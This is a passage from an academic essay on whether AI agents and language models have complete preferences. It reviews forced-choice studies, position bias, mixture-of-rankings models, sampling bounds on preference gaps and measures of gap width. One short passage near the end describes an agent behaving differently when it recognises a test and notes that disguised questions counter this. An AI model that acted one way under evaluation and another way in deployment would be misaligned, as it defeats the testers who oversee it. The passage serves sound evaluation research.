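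Resetting also makes a paid deferral easier to interpret. Suppose the booking agent can choose between the train and a 53% ticket now, or pay a small fee to face the same choice in a new session. If the tester tells the agent it will learn nothing in between, the agent can't be paying for information. It may still defer because its developers trained it to leave difficult choices to the traveller.

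Payment is harder to reproduce with an AI agent. A promise of $30 gives an agent no reason to answer truthfully unless it believes the promise and wants money or something that money buys. The tester could instead let the answers determine which bookings the agent makes, but this works only if the agent cares about the bookings, which is part of what the tester is trying to find out. Training the agent with a reward based on the payment rule could change the answers that the rule is meant to make truthful. Under Halevy and colleagues' rule, a single number earns slightly more on average than an interval, so training would teach an agent to report single numbers even if its preferences had gaps. An agent that is good at arithmetic might work this out without training.

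If the tester can read the agent's internal scores, they can check whether the scores predict its choices when it can no longer answer "undecided". A close match could mean that the agent was hiding a preference, but it could also mean that the scores reflect how the agent chooses when it has no preference.

"Undecided" may also be a refusal that the agent learned in training. Nielsen and Rigotti's checks can help detect this, and they don't depend on payment. The tester can ask the agent to compare a lottery with itself, a 60% chance of a flight with a 50% chance of the same flight, and pairs with hidden amounts that matter to the comparison in some cases but not in others. An agent that is undecided between the 60% and 50% chances is probably refusing to answer or has misunderstood the question. An agent may pass these checks and still have learned to refuse on certain topics, so the tester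 can also change the subject matter, for example from travel to medicine, while keeping the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes the same. If the agent becomes undecided between a 60% and a 50% chance of success for the same medical treatment, the topic has triggered the answer.

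## What tests of language models have measured

Most tests of language models use forced choices, so researchers have to infer a model's preferences from the pattern of its answers. Some studies still report a completeness score, but they calculate it so differently that the same behaviour can count for completeness in one study and against it in another. All the models in the studies below were released before autumn 2026.

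### Confidence as a proxy for completeness

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and five proprietary models on a list of 500 outcomes. Each outcome is a short sentence, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers showed the model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond only with "A" or "B". In most experiments they put each question ten times in each order, with random sampling, and recorded the percentage of responses that chose each outcome. They asked about only some of the 124,750 possible pairs. After a random first batch, their procedure mostly picked pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons.

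Mazeika and colleagues used a model's average confidence as a proxy for completeness. Confidence is high if the model nearly always picks the same outcome from a pair and low if its answers split evenly. It rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that served as the measure of capability. The researchers interpret the rise as "a form of emerging completeness", but add that confident preferences might still be arranged at random, so they also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle.

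Confidence is a poor proxy for completeness because indifference lowers it, even though completeness permits indifference. An agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes and tosses a coin each time has complete preferences and the lowest possible confidence, 50%. If an agent has a strict preference in 90% of pairs and always acts on it, tossing a coin in the remaining pairs gives it an average confidence of 95%, whether it is indifferent there or has gaps in its preferences. If it has gaps there and settles them by a fixed rule, its average confidence is 100%. The rise in confidence with capability could therefore mean that larger models have fewer gaps, are indifferent less often, misread fewer questions or break ties more consistently.

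Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the results depend on the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, changed the option labels and placed long software logs before it. The estimated utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these versions, so the overall ranking does not come from one wording. But the outcomes range from an asteroid disaster to a gift of half a million dollars, so the correlation depends mostly on large differences in value. It would hardly change if the model reordered outcomes of similar value, which is where narrow gaps would be.

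### A single utility can fit the pattern of a gap

To estimate utilities, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity that follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and its own variance σ². The chance that the language model picks x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The larger the language model, the better its fitted utilities predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fit.

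A good fit does not rule out gaps, because this model gives each option its own variance and can therefore reproduce the small-improvement pattern. It matches the booking agent's invented results in that test when the train has a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and each ticket has a standard deviation of 0.0075. An agent with a gap could therefore fit the model well on those three pairs, and the only sign of the gap would be the train's large variance.

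The researchers also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and the probes worked better on larger models. This shows that the model contains the information needed to predict its choices. But a probe is built to give a number for every outcome, so the objection to the argument from numerical scores also applies to it.

### When a model always answers "A"

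Language models often favour an option because of its position or label. In five randomly chosen pairs of outcomes where each model had low confidence, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They averaged the answers over both orders, so a model that always says "A" counts as choosing each outcome half the time.

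They argue that such answers express indifference. Their main evidence is that, across a wide range of models, the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better when answers are averaged over both orders. They also report that GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car. It takes the money in both orders if the sum is $10,000, and the car in both orders if the sum is $1,000. Its choice depends on the amount, so its fixed answer at $3,000 does not mean that it ignores the options.

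The example comes close to a small-improvement test, but its steps are too large. GPT-4o might be indifferent between the car and $3,000. It might instead have a gap that runs from $2,000 to $6,000. Or it might have complete preferences, value the car at $4,000, and let position decide whenever the two values are fairly close. All three would produce the same six answers. The improvement in prediction doesn't distinguish between them either, because averaging removes the effect of position whatever its cause.

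We would learn more from a smaller increase in the money. Suppose GPT-4o chooses $3,100 over $3,000 in both orders, but still answers "A" in both orders when the choice is between $3,100 and the car. If its preferences are transitive, it cannot be indifferent between the car and $3,000. The tester would still have to rule out that position has more influence on comparisons between unlike things.

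Tak and colleagues instead count the same behaviour as a violation of completeness. Their test asks each question with the options in both orders, and a model passes only if it selects the same option both times. Replies such as "undecidable" or "incomparable" also count as violations. A model that always says "A" is therefore indifferent, and so consistent with completeness, according to one study, but has incomplete preferences according to the other. The answers alone don't establish either conclusion, because an agent can choose by position both when it is indifferent between the options and when it cannot compare them.

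In the sample question, the model must choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, answering only "A", "B" or "Indifferent". A model with a gap in its preferences can't reveal it without disobeying that instruction, because any permitted answer will look like a preference or indifference. The stated scoring rule also doesn't specify whether answering "Indifferent" in both orders counts as a pass. On a strict reading it doesn't, because the model has selected neither option. Indifference would then lower the model's score, as it does on the confidence measure.

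A transcript in the paper shows that a reply of "Indifferent" can mean something other than indifference. In its reasoning about these two sums, the language model Qwen3-8B wrote that the better choice depends on the interest rate, which the question does not give, and that it therefore could not determine the answer. It then replied "Indifferent". A person who reasoned this way would probably have said "I don't know" if that had been an option.

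In another transcript, the same model was offered $20 or $30. It reasoned that it has no personal preferences and cannot receive money, and concluded that it should say "Indifferent", but answered "B", the $30 option. That answer looks like a clear preference, though a tester who saw only the reasoning would have predicted "Indifferent". Tak and colleagues had the models always produce the most probable next word, so random sampling does not explain the mismatch.

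### Probability on the offered labels

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use another definition of completeness. They tested twelve models, seven with public weights and five proprietary, none of which reasoned before answering. Each question describes two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, asks for "A or B only", and ends with "I choose Option". For the models with public weights, the completeness score is the total probability that the model gives to the offered labels as its next token. A model that gives 0.50 to "A", 0.45 to "B" and 0.05 to everything else scores 0.95. For the proprietary models, they used the share of sampled replies that they could read as a valid label.

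The completeness scores run from 0.758 for Llama 3.1 (70B) to 1.000 for six of the twelve models. They measure whether a model answers in the required format, not whether it can compare the portfolios. A model that picks between "A" and "B" at random scores 1. As Buchanan and Foster point out, blocking every token except "A" and "B" would also raise a model's score to 1, without changing the relative odds of the two. A low score could come from a refusal, a report that the model cannot compare the portfolios, or a habit of starting with a formatting symbol. Despite its low completeness score, Llama 3.1 (70B) has a perfect score for transitivity.

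The same study contains a test that shows how little the labels may reveal. In 170 questions, both options were the same portfolio. Since any agent with a weak preference for each option over itself is indifferent here, nothing but position or label can favour one answer. The score is

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model always gives the same label. Half of this score is the average share of the less favoured label.

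| Model | Probability on the labels | Identical-option score | Share of the less favoured label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | under 0.03% |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.05% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 40% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | under 0.03% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 42% |
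| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 13% |

Several models with perfect completeness scores pick almost entirely by position when neither option is better. Among the seven models with public weights, all but Gemma 4 favoured the first option. A tester who asked the question only once, or many times with the options in the same order, would see what looks like a firm preference.

Buchanan and Foster consider this bias harmless because it makes no difference which of two identical portfolios the model takes. They say the bias appears only when the options are identical or nearly so. If they are right, the model uses position to break ties, which fits the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that a model can express indifference by always giving the same label. But tests with identical options show only what a model does when it is indifferent, not whether it does something else when it has a gap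 in its preferences.

It is also uncertain how quickly the bias fades. For Qwen 3 (14B), the identical-option score implies that being listed first adds about 7.6 to the log odds of an option being chosen. In Buchanan and Foster's fitted utility function for this model, one percentage point of expected return adds 0.632. If position had the same effect in every question, it would be equivalent to about 12 percentage points of return, enough to decide many ordinary choices between portfolios.

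To remove the bias, they ask most questions in both orders and take half the difference between the two log odds. Suppose position adds c to the log odds of "A", and the better portfolio adds d when it is labeled "A" and subtracts d when it is labeled "B". Half the difference is ((c + d) − (c − d))/2 = d, so position cancels out. But the corrected number is almost never exactly zero, so a model that answers "A" about 99.9% of the time in both orders is still counted as having a preference if the two rates differ slightly. The researchers' tests of transitivity use only the sign of this number, so they can detect cyclic preferences but not incomplete ones.

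### How five agents would score

Suppose five agents each choose many times between the train and a 53% ticket, with the order of the two options switched halfway through. The table shows each agent's results on the three measures of completeness.

| Agent | Complete on this pair? | Average confidence | Same option in both orders | Probability on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, tosses a coin | yes | 50% | half the time | 1 |
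| Prefers the ticket, but always names the first option | yes | 50% | never | 1 |
| Prefers the ticket, but refuses to choose | yes | no data | never | 0 |
| Has a gap, settles it in favour of the train | no | 100% | always | 1 |
| Has a gap and says so | no | no data | never | 0 |

Only one agent in the table gets the highest score on every measure, and it has a preferential gap. An agent that strictly preferred the train would get the same scores. The agent that refuses and the agent that reports its gap also get identical scores, although only the first has a preference.

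### Tests that use lotteries

Most test questions so far have been about sure outcomes. If a model neither preferred one of a kayak and a horse to the other nor was indifferent between them, that would refute completeness over lotteries. But a complete ranking of sure outcomes can support the axiom only when combined with other assumptions, such as independence.

Mazeika and colleagues separately tested models on lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the expected value of the utilities they had estimated for its outcomes. The average difference between the two was smaller in more capable models. The same was true for events with unstated probabilities, where they compared, for example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the utilities of individual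 candidates winning. In this second test, the correlation between the size of the difference and the MMLU score was about −0.68.

These results bear on whether a model treats lotteries as expected utility theory requires, but they cannot reveal gaps in its preferences, because the method first assigns a utility to every lottery. The booking agent would pass even if it tossed a coin whenever a comparison fell in a gap. Comparisons with standby tickets would then place each lottery in the middle of its gap. The train would get a utility of about 0.53, and an even chance of the train or a 70% ticket would get about 0.615, as expected utility theory predicts from the train's utility.

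Tak and colleagues use lotteries to test continuity and independence. In the sample continuity test, the model chooses between $20 for certain and a lottery that pays either $30 or $10, and the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The model does well if it switches its choice once. In the sample independence test, it chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20. Both lotteries pay $10 otherwise.

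The prompts for both tests tell the model that its goal is to maximise its monetary gain. The lottery's expected payment reaches $20 when the chance of $30 is 50%, so a model that follows the instruction and calculates correctly will switch there, even if it would have had a different preference, or none, without the instruction. The researchers gave an explicit goal because they needed a known order among the options to build the mixtures, but this means the questions about lotteries mostly measure arithmetic and instruction-following. The completeness questions could reveal something about the model's own preferences because they need not set a goal, but the sample question for that test concerns sure sums of money.

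The portfolios in Buchanan and Foster involve risk, but their descriptions do not specify particular lotteries. Many different lotteries have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. Some have a small chance of disaster and others do not, and an investor might care about the difference. We therefore cannot infer from a choice between two such descriptions how the model would compare two particular lotteries.

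Even so, the models' answers were mostly consistent. All twelve gave the higher probability to a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. When two comparisons among three portfolios implied the third, the third agreed in 86% of cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku and in 96% to 100% for the others. However, adding a worse third portfolio often changed the odds between the original two. The direction of a model's preference was much more stable than its strength, so it is risky to infer indifference or a preferential gap from how evenly the answers split in one format.

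All the models also passed a test of continuity. The researchers moved step by step from a portfolio that the model preferred to a reference portfolio to one that it liked less than the reference. The model passed if its log odds of choosing the portfolio over the reference crossed zero on the way, which they treat as a point of indifference. An agent with a gap in its preferences would also pass. If it settles gaps at a fixed value, its log odds cross zero at that value, and if it tosses a coin, they are zero throughout the gap.

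### More inconsistency than one noisy ranking allows

The studies above look for a single ranking with some noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking is enough to predict a model's choices. They gave seven models with public weights four tasks of 50 items each: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two American cities has more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. They asked about all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four wordings and both orders, and gave the items random labels. The models had to choose one item from every pair.

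Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity. Write p(x, y) for the share of times that the model picks x over y. If p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least one half, the condition requires that

p(x, z) ≥ the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z).

In the small-improvement test, the booking agent picked the 54% ticket over the train 52% of the time instead of at least 97%, a shortfall of 45 percentage points.

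Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by their average share of wins and calculated the average shortfall over all triples, counting a triple with no shortfall as zero. Random sampling would produce some shortfall even if the condition held, so they compared the real shortfalls with those from a simulated model. That model gives each item one score, and its chance of picking one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly all combinations of language model and task. When the researchers held the wording and order fixed, the shortfalls were still significant in every combination, so averaging over prompts or positions does not explain them. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the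 old woman rather than the athlete.

The result rules out a single ranking with independent noise that has the same distribution for every item. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy the condition, but this is true only if the noise has the same distribution for every item. Mazeika and colleagues use a version of Thurstone's model that gives each outcome its own variance, and the train example shows that this version can produce a shortfall of 0.45 with one mean utility per option. So part of the inconsistency could come from some items being harder to evaluate than others, and a model could have complete preferences and still fail this test.

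### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Their mixture model first picks a ranking k with probability π_k. With probability α_k it then chooses between the two items at random, and otherwise it follows the scores θ in that ranking, with some noise. The chance of picking x over y under ranking k is

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_k(x) − θ_k(y)))).

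The random part allows for models that refuse to choose in difficult moral cases or say they are picking at random. Refusal, indifference and a gap in preferences all raise α, so α does not distinguish between them.

Mixing consistent rankings can produce cycles, as it can in elections. If a model ranks three jokes in the order XYZ a third of the time, YZX a third, and ZXY a third, it picks X over Y two thirds of the time, and does the same for Y over Z and Z over X.

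The researchers count the rankings with a measure that equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight, about 1.4 if two split it 90% to 10%, and 2 if two share it equally. For the moral dilemmas, the measure was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.57 for a set of human answers. But Gemma 4 31B needed more than three rankings for the jokes, so the number depends on the task as well as the model. In checks on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five, so the highest values are the least certain.

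A mixture looks much like the multi-utility representation, in which an agent prefers one lottery to another only if all its utility functions agree on the ranking. Suppose the booking agent picks one of its two values for the train, 0.51 or 0.55, at random before each choice. It always chooses the 54% ticket over the 52% ticket, and chooses each ticket over the train half the time. Except in exact ties, it chooses between any two lotteries with the same frequencies as an agent that has preference gaps and settles them by tossing a fair coin.

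But the frequencies do not show that the agent has gaps, because its preferences may be complete at every moment and change from one moment to the next. Conversely, if an agent has gaps but settles all of them at 0.53, a single ranking is enough to describe its choices. The mixture model specifies how often each ranking determines the answer, while the multi-utility theorem has no such weights and does not cover what an agent does when its functions disagree.

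The two factual tasks give another reason not to read the rankings as sets of values. OLMo 3 7B needed 4.86 rankings for city populations, and Qwen 2.5 14B needed 4.48 for half-lives. These questions have correct answers, so the different rankings presumably reflect different mistakes or rules of thumb. The same could be true of some rankings for jokes and moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, and do not identify the mechanism. Their tasks contain no lotteries, so the results do not show whether the separate rankings would satisfy independence.

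### Preferences that predict choices but not effort

A single ranking that predicts a model's choices very well may not influence anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting different policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and with at least 88.9% accuracy for every model in every area.

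They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the promise.

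If the fitted preferences motivated the models, the texts written for a preferred outcome should have been better. They won only 51.2% of the decided comparisons (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The models were able to write better when directly urged to make an effort. Those texts won 76.8% of the time, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved its texts, which won 61.2% of the time.

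A promised outcome could sometimes matter. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for a competition with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them, so the low win rate may reflect that training rather than a ranking of outcomes.

The null result does not show that the models lack preferences. A model may not believe that its essay will lead a sponsor to save anyone, or may do its usual work whatever the prize. A person might also prefer one charity to another without translating any better when the work benefits it. But the result makes it harder for a mentalist to treat the fitted utilities as the states that guide a model's behaviour in general. For a behaviourist, it means that a ranking inferred from one kind of question covers choices of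 that kind and need not extend to longer tasks.

Mazeika and colleagues found more favourable evidence when they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and compared the replies with the utilities they had estimated from forced choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. These questions still ask the model to state a choice, so they are closer to the forced-choice test than an essay competition is. Neither finding bears directly on completeness, because an agent with gaps in its preferences could settle them in the same way in both formats, and an agent with complete preferences could ignore them when it writes.

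The 94.4% accuracy doesn't establish completeness either. An agent with gaps in its preferences is still perfectly predictable if it settles every gap at 0.53. Accuracy also depends on which pairs the researchers hold out, because choices between outcomes far apart in the ranking are easier to predict than choices between outcomes close together.

### Adding an answer for "cannot compare"

The obvious improvement is to let the model say that it cannot compare two options, as some experiments on people did. A study of how models reason about other people's preferences suggests that this answer needs careful checks. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the openly available OSS-120B incomplete information about what someone prefers. Some questions could be answered from this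 information. The models did much worse on the others, where the correct reply was that nobody could tell.

One task gave the models a ranking of single items and asked them to compare two bundles of those items. The ranking determines how the bundles compare if each item in one can be paired with a different item in the other that is at least as good. Otherwise the bundles are incomparable without a further assumption. In almost all such cases, all four models preferred the bundle with the best single item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had twenty. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

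When the comparisons formed only a partial order, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer that did not follow from them, or objected that the question was badly specified. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended instead to stop searching too early and declare items incomparable although a chain of comparisons connected them. A multiple-choice format that included the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini recognise incomparable items, but Claude then also chose that option when the information was sufficient.

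Hosseini and colleagues did not ask the models about their own preferences, and a model might handle those questions differently. But the errors they found could easily affect a test for gaps. A model that fills in missing rankings would appear to have fewer gaps than it does, and one that overuses the undecided answer would appear to have more. A tester can check for both errors by first describing the booking agent's rule to the model, with the train worth 0.51 on one scale and 0.55 on the other, and asking how that agent ranks the train against different tickets. The correct answers are that the agent cannot compare the train with a 53% ticket and that it prefers a 60% ticket to the train. If the model gets these cases wrong, its answers about whether it can compare two options of its own are weak evidence of whether it has a gap.

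## How much a limited test can establish

Finitely many answers cannot prove that an agent's preferences are complete, but they can support weaker claims. A tester may be able to say that the agent has no gaps among a finite list of lotteries, that gaps are rare among pairs drawn in a certain way, or that any gaps are narrow.

A finite list is the simplest case. If the booking agent only ever chooses among 12 fixed options, there are 66 pairs, and the tester can ask about all of them. Even then, the test can miss a gap in a pair it covers. If one run detects a given gap half the time and the runs' errors are independent, five runs will all miss it about 3% of the time. The result also covers only those 12 options, so adding a thirteenth requires 12 new comparisons.

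### A bound on how common gaps are

When there are too many pairs to cover, the tester can draw some at random under a stated sampling rule. Suppose that a drawn pair is a gap with probability e, and that the test detects a gap with probability s, its sensitivity. Each drawn pair then reveals a gap with probability se. If the tester draws m pairs independently, the chance that all of them pass is

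(1 − se)^m.

To exclude a share of 1% or more at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough pairs to bring this chance below 5% when e is 1%. That takes 299 pairs with a perfect test, where the chance is 0.99^m, and 598 pairs with a sensitivity of one half, where it is 0.995^m. As a rule of thumb, the tester needs about 3/(se) pairs.

| Share of gaps to exclude | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
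| 5% or more | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

The total number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so 299 draws are as informative about a billion pairs as about a million. But the draws have to be independent. A tester who asked about all 300 pairs that can be formed from 25 lotteries would not have 300 independent draws, because one unusual lottery would affect 24 of them.

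The 95% is the rate at which the procedure detects an agent with gaps in 1% of pairs, so such an agent still passes about one test in 20. If a developer trains 20 versions of an agent, all with gaps in 1% of pairs, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Readers will be misled if the developer reports the successful test without the failures.

### The share depends on the sampling rule

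For the booking agent that values the train at 0.51 and 0.55, e is exactly 1/75 if the tester draws both lotteries uniformly from the triangle. In a third of such pairs, one lottery gives a higher chance of the flight and the other a lower chance of no booking. Within that third, the ratio of flight chance lost to train chance gained is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The pair is a gap when this ratio falls between 0.51 and 0.55, which happens in 4% of these cases, or one in 75 of all pairs.

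This agent has a 1.8% chance of passing a perfect test of 299 pairs. The agent with the values 0.501 and 0.504 has a gap in one pair in a thousand and passes the same test 74% of the time. This is consistent with the bound, since that agent's share of gaps is below 1%.

The share of pairs that are gaps depends on the sampling rule, even for the same agent. If the tester compares the sure train with standby tickets whose chances are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, 4% of the pairs are gaps for the first agent. None are gaps if both lotteries are standby tickets, or if all probabilities are whole tenths, as on the grid that missed every gap. A statement such as "fewer than 1% of pairs are gaps" therefore has no definite meaning unless the sampling rule is given.

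### False alarms

A test can also signal a gap where there is none. Suppose it does so for 5% of the pairs that an agent can compare. Over 299 pairs, it will signal about 15 gaps for an agent with complete preferences, and the chance that it signals none is less than one in four million. For an agent with gaps in 1% of pairs, it will signal about 18. Chance alone typically moves the total by about four, so the tester can't tell these agents apart by counting the gaps signaled.

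The tester therefore has to retest each pair that sets off an alarm. If errors are independent, one retest reduces the 15 false alarms to fewer than one, and a second reduces them to about 0.04. Repeating the same question won't remove errors with a lasting cause. If the agent misreads a particular phrase, it will misread it again, so the retest should use new wording and preferably a different kind of question.

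Retesting also misses some real gaps. If each of three rounds independently detects a gap 90% of the time, only 73% of gaps are detected in all three, so the s in the formula has to be the sensitivity of the whole procedure.

### Estimating sensitivity on agents with known gaps

A tester can estimate s by building agents whose gaps are known and counting how many the test finds. For example, a programmer could write a planner that ranks lotteries only when two stored utility functions agree and tosses a coin otherwise. If the test finds 80 of 100 known gaps, the estimate is 0.8. A cautious tester would use the lower 95% confidence limit, about 0.72. The tester would then need 415 pairs, rather than 373, to exclude a 1% share.

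The estimate may not apply to the agent under test, because sensitivity depends on how wide the gaps are. Suppose the tester uses small-improvement tests, moving a little probability between no booking and the flight in one of the two lotteries, once in each direction. The test finds a gap if at least one of the changed lotteries is still in the gap. If pairs are drawn uniformly from the triangle and the agent answers without errors, we can calculate the share of gaps the test finds.

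| Values of the train | Change of 0.5 percentage points | Change of 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.55 | 86% | 99% |
| 0.51 and 0.52 | 13% | 90% |
| 0.501 and 0.504 | none | 38% |

A tester who measured 86% sensitivity on the first agent would be badly wrong to assume the same for the second. The built agents should therefore have gaps as narrow as those the tester wants to exclude, and the tester should use the smallest change that the agent reliably responds to.

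How an agent settles its gaps matters even more. The planner tosses a coin, but the agent under test might settle every gap at 0.53 and never mention it. No test based on choices between lotteries would detect these gaps, so s would be zero. If the tester trains a language model to have gaps, the training may also teach it to report them, making the test look more sensitive than it is for a model without that training.

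A tester who doesn't trust any estimate of s can still bound the product se. After 299 passes, they can rule out that 1% or more of pairs are gaps *that this test would detect*.

### What the bound leaves out

An agent can have few gaps overall and still have them in the cases that matter most. Suppose one pair in 200 involves a traveller who will miss an operation without a booking, and the agent has a gap in every such pair and in no others. A perfect test of 299 random pairs would include none of them 22% of the time. The tester would then correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of pairs are gaps. A tester who cares about these cases has to sample them separately and state a separate bound for them.

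The bound also applies only to the agent that took the test. A new version of the model, a changed instruction or a long conversation history may alter its preferences. Information alone can also widen a gap in preferences, at least where the agent does not know the probabilities. In an example from Karni and Vierø, someone thinks the chance of drawing a blue ball from an urn is between one third and two thirds. They then learn that the urn contains no yellow balls and update each probability they had considered possible. The range for blue becomes one half to one, so there are now more lotteries that they cannot rank against a bet on blue.

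An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it names an option firmly in every test but hesitates over the same choice at work, s is zero, and (1 − se)^m equals 1 however many pairs the tester draws. Disguising the questions as ordinary booking requests makes recognition less likely. An estimate of s from built agents that cannot recognise tests doesn't account for this change in behaviour.

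### Searching for hard pairs

Most pairs in a random sample will be easy for the agent to compare. A tester who wants to refute completeness will do better to choose pairs where gaps are likely: pairs that set one of the agent's goals against another, pairs of nearly equal value, and pairs with outcomes that the agent has rarely met, such as an overnight ferry.

*Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) models agents that have an underlying ranking but treat two options as incomparable or indifferent unless they are at least a certain number of places apart. Suppose there are 100 options and an agent fails to distinguish only neighbours in the ranking. Neighbours make up 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so a randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 50 chance of being one the agent doesn't distinguish. A tester who knows the approximate order can target these pairs, but would still have to tell incomparability from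 indifference.

The booking agent's gaps are easy to find in the same way. A random pair from the triangle has a 1 in 75 chance of being a gap, but the repeated-halving search for the train's break-even chance reached a gap at the fifth comparison.

The sampling formula doesn't apply to the results of such a search. If 20 of 100 hard pairs are gaps, completeness is false, but the share of gaps among ordinary pairs may still be tiny. If none of the 100 are gaps, the tester has learned more than they would have from 100 easy pairs, but only if the tester was right about where gaps are likely. The procedure in *Utility Engineering* mostly picked pairs of outcomes with close estimated utilities, so it resembles a targeted search. The raw share of evenly split answers in its data would therefore be a poor estimate of the share among all pairs.

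A tester can use both random sampling and searching for gaps if they count the results separately. They can fix the randomly drawn list of pairs before asking any questions, then search freely. A gap found by either method refutes completeness, but only the random sample counts toward the bound.

### Measuring the width of a gap

Karni and Vierø measure the width of the gaps in an agent's preferences rather than their number. For a lottery over sums of money, the agent's "taste incompleteness" is the difference between the highest and lowest sure amounts that it can neither prefer to the lottery nor rank below it. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of $90 or $110. If an agent strictly prefers the lottery to any sure amount below $99, strictly prefers any sure amount above $100 to the lottery, and can't rank the amounts in between against it, its taste incompleteness at that lottery is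 $1.

They define a similar measure for bets on events whose probabilities are unknown: the range of known winning chances, with the same prizes, that the agent cannot rank against the bet. A third measure compares such a bet with sure amounts, so it combines uncertainty about the odds with uncertainty about how to value risk. These two uncertainties interact, so the third measure is not simply the sum of the other two.

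The taste measure depends on the lottery. For small risks, it is approximately

½ × (highest risk aversion − lowest risk aversion) × variance,

where risk aversion is the standard Arrow–Pratt measure of how sharply a utility function bends. An agent with one risk-neutral function and one with a constant risk aversion of 0.02 per dollar has the gap of about $1 in the example. For an even chance of nothing or $200, the same agent has a gap of about $66. A tester who reported only the first number would give a false picture of how the agent handles large risks.

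The booking agent's outcomes are not sums of money, but its standby tickets can serve the same purpose. Measured in tickets, its gap at the train is 0.04 wide. For three outcomes and an agent that satisfies the axioms of the multi-utility theorem, the share of gaps under the uniform rule is a third of this width. Without the independence axiom, the width does not determine the share.

Karni and Vierø also propose a way to get truthful reports of the width. In a version adapted to the train, the agent would name two chances, and the tester would then draw a ticket at random. The agent would get the train if the ticket's chance is below the lower number, and the ticket if its chance is above the higher one. If the chance is between the two numbers, the agent could choose later, but both options would be slightly worse. This penalty gives the agent a reason not to report too wide a range.

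This works under Karni and Vierø's assumption that an agent with a gap receives a random signal, such as an impulse or a piece of information, before it finally chooses, which gives it a reason to wait. An agent that knows it will settle every gap at 0.53 has no reason to wait, so it would name 0.53 twice and appear to have no gap. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that this happens under several rules an agent might use to complete its preferences, including pessimism about unknown odds and staying with the status quo.

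On a finite set of options, one can instead measure how far a preference is from being complete. In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) compare two preferences by counting, across all menus, the options that one would allow the agent to choose and the other would not. The best approximation is the complete preference with the lowest total. Suppose the options are the train, a 52% ticket and a 54% ticket, and the booking agent prefers the 54% ticket to the 52% one but cannot rank the train against either. The best approximation ties the train with the 54% ticket and puts both above the 52% one. The only difference is that the agent's own preference also allows it to choose the 52% ticket when the only alternative is the train.

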